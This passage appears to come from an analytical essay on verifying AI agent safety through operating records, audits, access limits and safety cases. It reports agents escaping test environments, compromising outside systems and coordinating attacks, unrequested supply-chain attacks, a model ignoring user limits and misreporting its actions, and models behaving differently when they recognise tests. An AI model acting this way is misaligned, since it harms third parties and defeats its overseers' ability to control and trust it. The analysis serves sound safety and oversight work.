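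An autonomy certificate doesn't show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can make money once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click. Their method for measuring autonomy doesn't show that an agent is safe either. A tester runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds human help round by round until the agent succeeds often enough. Suppose the pass mark is 90%. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone, 85% when someone approves its actions and 93% when someone also advises it would count as level 3. But an agent that completed 95% alone by ignoring its instructions might count as level 5, so an authority would need a separate test of whether the agent respects its limits.

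Many users already relax their approvals without any certificate. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

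Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight, and now watch the agent and step in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but the data don't show whether what users did was safe, because nobody counted the harmful actions that users should have interrupted and didn't.

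*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding tool that uses a person's past approvals to decide how often to ask for more. In one test, a simulated user had approved 95% of requests, so the tool stopped requiring approval for low-risk plans, though changes to security-sensitive files could still trigger a request. This would save a careful user a lot of time. But someone who approves everything without reading it would also have a high approval rate, and so would get fewer chances to catch a mistake. Approvals are therefore evidence of reliability only if the person giving them would have noticed an error.

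### Four conditions that make a record useful

A driverless taxi's record is useful evidence because driving meets four conditions reasonably well:

- A bounded task: the car drives passengers along mapped streets, within operating limits.
- Countable exposure and harms: companies count miles, and a serious crash usually comes to the attention of the police, a hospital or an insurer.
- A stable version: the software changes slowly enough for last month's miles to be evidence about this month's car.
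- Behaviour that testing doesn't change: the car brakes for a pedestrian in the same way whether or not a regulator is watching.

None of these four holds perfectly even for taxis, since Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, but with agents all four can fail at once.

### Whether the task is bounded

Zhu and Cai argue that a test result applies to a whole configuration: the model, the software that gives it tools and memory, the setting it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates the work. The same model with a new tool is in effect a new system. A narrow coding agent may therefore be easier to verify than a more capable model that operates someone's online accounts, because programmers can test the coding agent's code and inspect every change. Zhu and Cai would expand what an agent may do only where evidence shows, among other things, that its authority is limited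 and that people can detect failures and recover from them.

The best-known measurements of agents use tasks much tidier than ordinary work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task an agent can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR put this "time horizon" at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at a 50% chance of success. At 80%, it was a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which relays a post by the academic Ethan Mollick. Requiring 80% reliability therefore cuts the length of the task to about a fifth, though the exact ratio is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

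Even 80% is far too low for most unsupervised work. An agent that succeeds at each of five independent tasks 80% of the time completes all five only 33% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no published figure for 99% because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR chooses. When it adopted a larger set in January 2026, its figures for 14 models changed somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error (METR 2026).

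These figures measure competence, not safety. An agent that gives up on a task has probably done no harm, while one that completes it by breaking into a database has done a lot of harm. So a long time horizon doesn't justify supervising an agent less, and it may justify supervising it more, since a more capable agent can do more damage.

### Counting actions and harms

By the zero-event rule derived earlier for road deaths, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a million is harmful needs about three million harmless actions. Anthropic's study drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email). Three million seems easy to reach, since three samples of that size would nearly be enough.

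But most of those actions could hardly have done any harm. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Three million similar actions would include about 24,000 irreversible ones, and a clean record on those would show only that fewer than one in 8,000 is harmful. To show that fewer than one in a million irreversible actions is harmful, the developer would need a clean record on about 375 million actions in total.

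The actions also have to be representative of the agent's future work. Suppose an agent meets a barrier, such as a website that refuses it access, once in every 10,000 actions, and the only danger is that it will force its way through. Three million actions would include 300 barriers. Even if the agent never forced its way through one, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 1% of barriers. If a new customer then gave it work with a barrier every 100 actions, it could cause harm once in every 10,000 actions, a hundred times the limit of one in a million that the clean record seemed to establish.

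Repeating familiar tasks doesn't solve this problem, because whether an agent fails depends heavily on the task. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using the model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More successes at the tasks it always completes would provide no evidence about the tasks it always fails.

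Counting the harms is even harder. A crash leaves a damaged car and often an injured person, but an agent might copy a customer's medical history to the wrong server without anyone noticing. Even Anthropic can't see everything its customers' agents do. For example, it couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real or simulated. It also relied on its own model, Claude, to classify the actions. There is no obvious human benchmark either, since nobody knows how many of an office worker's clicks and messages do harm.

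Finally, many copies of an agent can fail together. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The zero-event rule assumes that harmful events occur independently, and these clearly did not. Three million harmless actions by agents that never communicated would therefore be weak evidence that agents able to communicate are safe.

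### Whether a record survives a new version

The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models in simulations where they could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked them to do this. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
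|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (in a smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

These rates come from tests that gave the models an opportunity to attack, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, so they don't measure how often the models would attack in everyday use. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because no attacks in, say, 50 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. Still, a company that had relied on GPT-5.5's record when deciding how far to trust GPT-6 Astra would have made a serious mistake, so a new model may need to build its own record from the start.

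OpenAI found something similar when it tested the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the company shelved its plan to release the model in October, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, so a company that relied on an agent's own reports to count harms would miss some of them.

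Part of the difficulty is that making an agent better at ordinary tasks can also make it less safe. An agent that keeps trying is more useful, but the obstacle it gets past may be a security control. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

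The decision to shelve the model is a good example of withholding permission because the evidence fell short. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and the press accounts give no figures for how far short the model fell. An outside authority couldn't tell from those accounts whether the standard was high, or whether the next model will have met it.

An agent can change even without a new model. The principles from the Singapore meeting warn that an agent which keeps memories between sessions may no longer behave as it did at approval. They suggest monitoring the agent continuously, without relying on its own reports, and saving copies of its memory that staff can restore. Where the work allows it, a simpler remedy is to erase the memory after each task.

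### Behaviour that changes under test

Developers can test a new version faster by running it on stored tasks, since software can repeat a month of old work in hours. This helps only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

Cars can also behave differently in tests than on the road. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and limit pollution only during them. Engineers did that deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

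In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. After the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to remove this awareness, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and nobody can say how much would carry over to real use.

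Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its results might partly reflect the models' awareness of being in a simulation, and a model might attack a target more readily if it concludes that the target isn't real. METR's investigators thought that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored, and ordinary office work has no scoring system to find. But Eastern Eye reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued its simulated attacks after the testers had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of bounds, which is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the targets are real.

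The best way around the problem is for auditors to check real work afterwards, for example by picking actions at random from the previous week, so that there is no separate test for the model to recognise. This only works where the worst that can happen in a week is tolerable.

### An agent that issues refunds

All four conditions are much easier to meet when people restrict what an agent can do. Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. It can read the customer's message and the order, then either approve a refund of up to £50 to the original payment card or pass the request to a member of staff. It can't refuse anyone, so a customer who deserves a refund either gets one from the agent or has a person decide.

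The retailer should enforce the £50 limit in its payment system. An instruction to the model would be much weaker, since models sometimes disregard instructions. If the agent approves about 100 refunds a day, averaging £30, the retailer might also cap the daily total at £5,000. Refunds would then cost at most £5,000 a day, even if someone discovers a phrase that makes the agent approve everything.

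At 100 refunds a day, the retailer would need about 82 years to show that fewer than one refund in a million is wrong. It doesn't need that much evidence, because no single mistake can cost more than £50, so it can compare the agent with its own staff instead. Suppose the staff wrongly approve 2% of the refunds they issue, and auditors find 8 errors in a random sample of 1,000 of the agent's refunds. The agent's error rate is then 0.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.6%, so it is probably better than the staff. The retailer could get this result in the first month.

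When the retailer wants to use a new model, it can test the model on the 1,000 audited requests, without letting it pay anyone, and compare its answers with the auditors'. If the model does well, it could start with a £10 limit until auditors have checked some of its real refunds.

A good record at £50 is only partial evidence for a limit of £500. Larger refunds attract more determined fraudsters, so the requests would change. The retailer should raise the limit in steps and audit again after each increase, much as California makes a company gather new evidence before it can carry the public.

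Some risks remain however low the cap on payments is. For example, the agent might mention one customer's address in a message to another. The retailer could reduce this risk by having the agent choose from standard replies. As with the X-ray software, someone should also watch the totals and be able to switch the agent off.

### The same model with open internet access

Now suppose the retailer gives the same model a web browser, an email account and the instruction to resolve complaints however it can. A customer writes that her parcel is missing. The agent looks for the delivery record on the courier's website but is denied access. It might ask a member of staff, give up, or look for a way around the restriction. An audit of its refunds would not help predict which of these it would do.

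| Condition | Refund agent | Agent with open internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Approve up to £50, or pass the request on | Anything that might resolve a complaint |
| Countable exposure and harms | Refunds, which auditors can check against orders | Clicks and messages, with some harm to strangers the retailer never hears from |
| Stable version | The retailer fixes the model and its tools | The retailer fixes the model, but websites change daily |
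| Behaviour that testing doesn't change | Auditors sample real refunds afterwards | Testers have to stage the dangerous situations, and the model may recognise them |

The harm also has no natural upper limit. A bad refund costs at most £50, but online the agent might, at its worst, break into the systems of the courier, which never agreed to take part. No operating record a single retailer could collect would justify this kind of permission, however good the first few thousand cases looked.

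The retailer can restore some of the conditions without limiting the agent to refunds again. It could let the agent read courier websites on an approved list but not fill in forms on them, and have it draft emails for a person to send. If auditors find after a few months that staff never need to change one type of email, such as a request for proof of delivery, the retailer could let the agent send that type by itself.

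These restrictions make a general agent less able to deal with problems nobody planned for, and developers could object that this ability is most of what makes it useful. But access limits interfere with the work less than constant approvals do. Anthropic warns against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily improving safety (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). A restricted agent can run all day without an approval, as long as it stays within its limits. The restrictions matter most for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders, and according to Anthropic's figures, few actions are irreversible.

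### Safety cases before training continues

An unproven AI agent is harder to contain than an unproven self-driving taxi, which a company can keep on a test track. Both the July incident and a later one began during OpenAI's testing and training. In the later one, on 20 September 2026, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The same month, it called for safety cases before frontier training continues.

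A safety case for training is unlike the one for a taxi, because the system doesn't exist yet in the form that matters. Training is meant to change the model, so tests of how it behaves today may not apply next month. The case therefore has to rest mainly on the claim that the agent couldn't get out or do serious damage even if it tried. Outside assessors could check several parts of that claim:

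- Containment: they can try to reach the internet from inside the training environment by every route they can think of.
- Monitoring: they can plant forbidden actions and count how many the monitoring detects, and how quickly.
- Shutdown: they can order an unannounced stop in the middle of the night and time it. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 4,500 actions in two and a half hours.
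- Records: they can compare the agent's logs with those of the network, to find actions that the agent's logs leave out.

It is much harder for assessors to verify that no gap remains. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find new security vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them without human help. If a model is better at this than the assessors, their failure to find a way out is little evidence that the model couldn't find one. They would need to use the strongest available models to search for gaps, and repeat the search as training continues.

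They also need to know what result would be good enough. Eastern Eye, citing the Washington Post, reports that OpenAI will keep its training paused until it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. Outsiders can't check a company's confidence, but a safety case could instead commit the company beforehand to measurable targets, such as detecting 95% of planted violations and stopping a run within five minutes of an alert.
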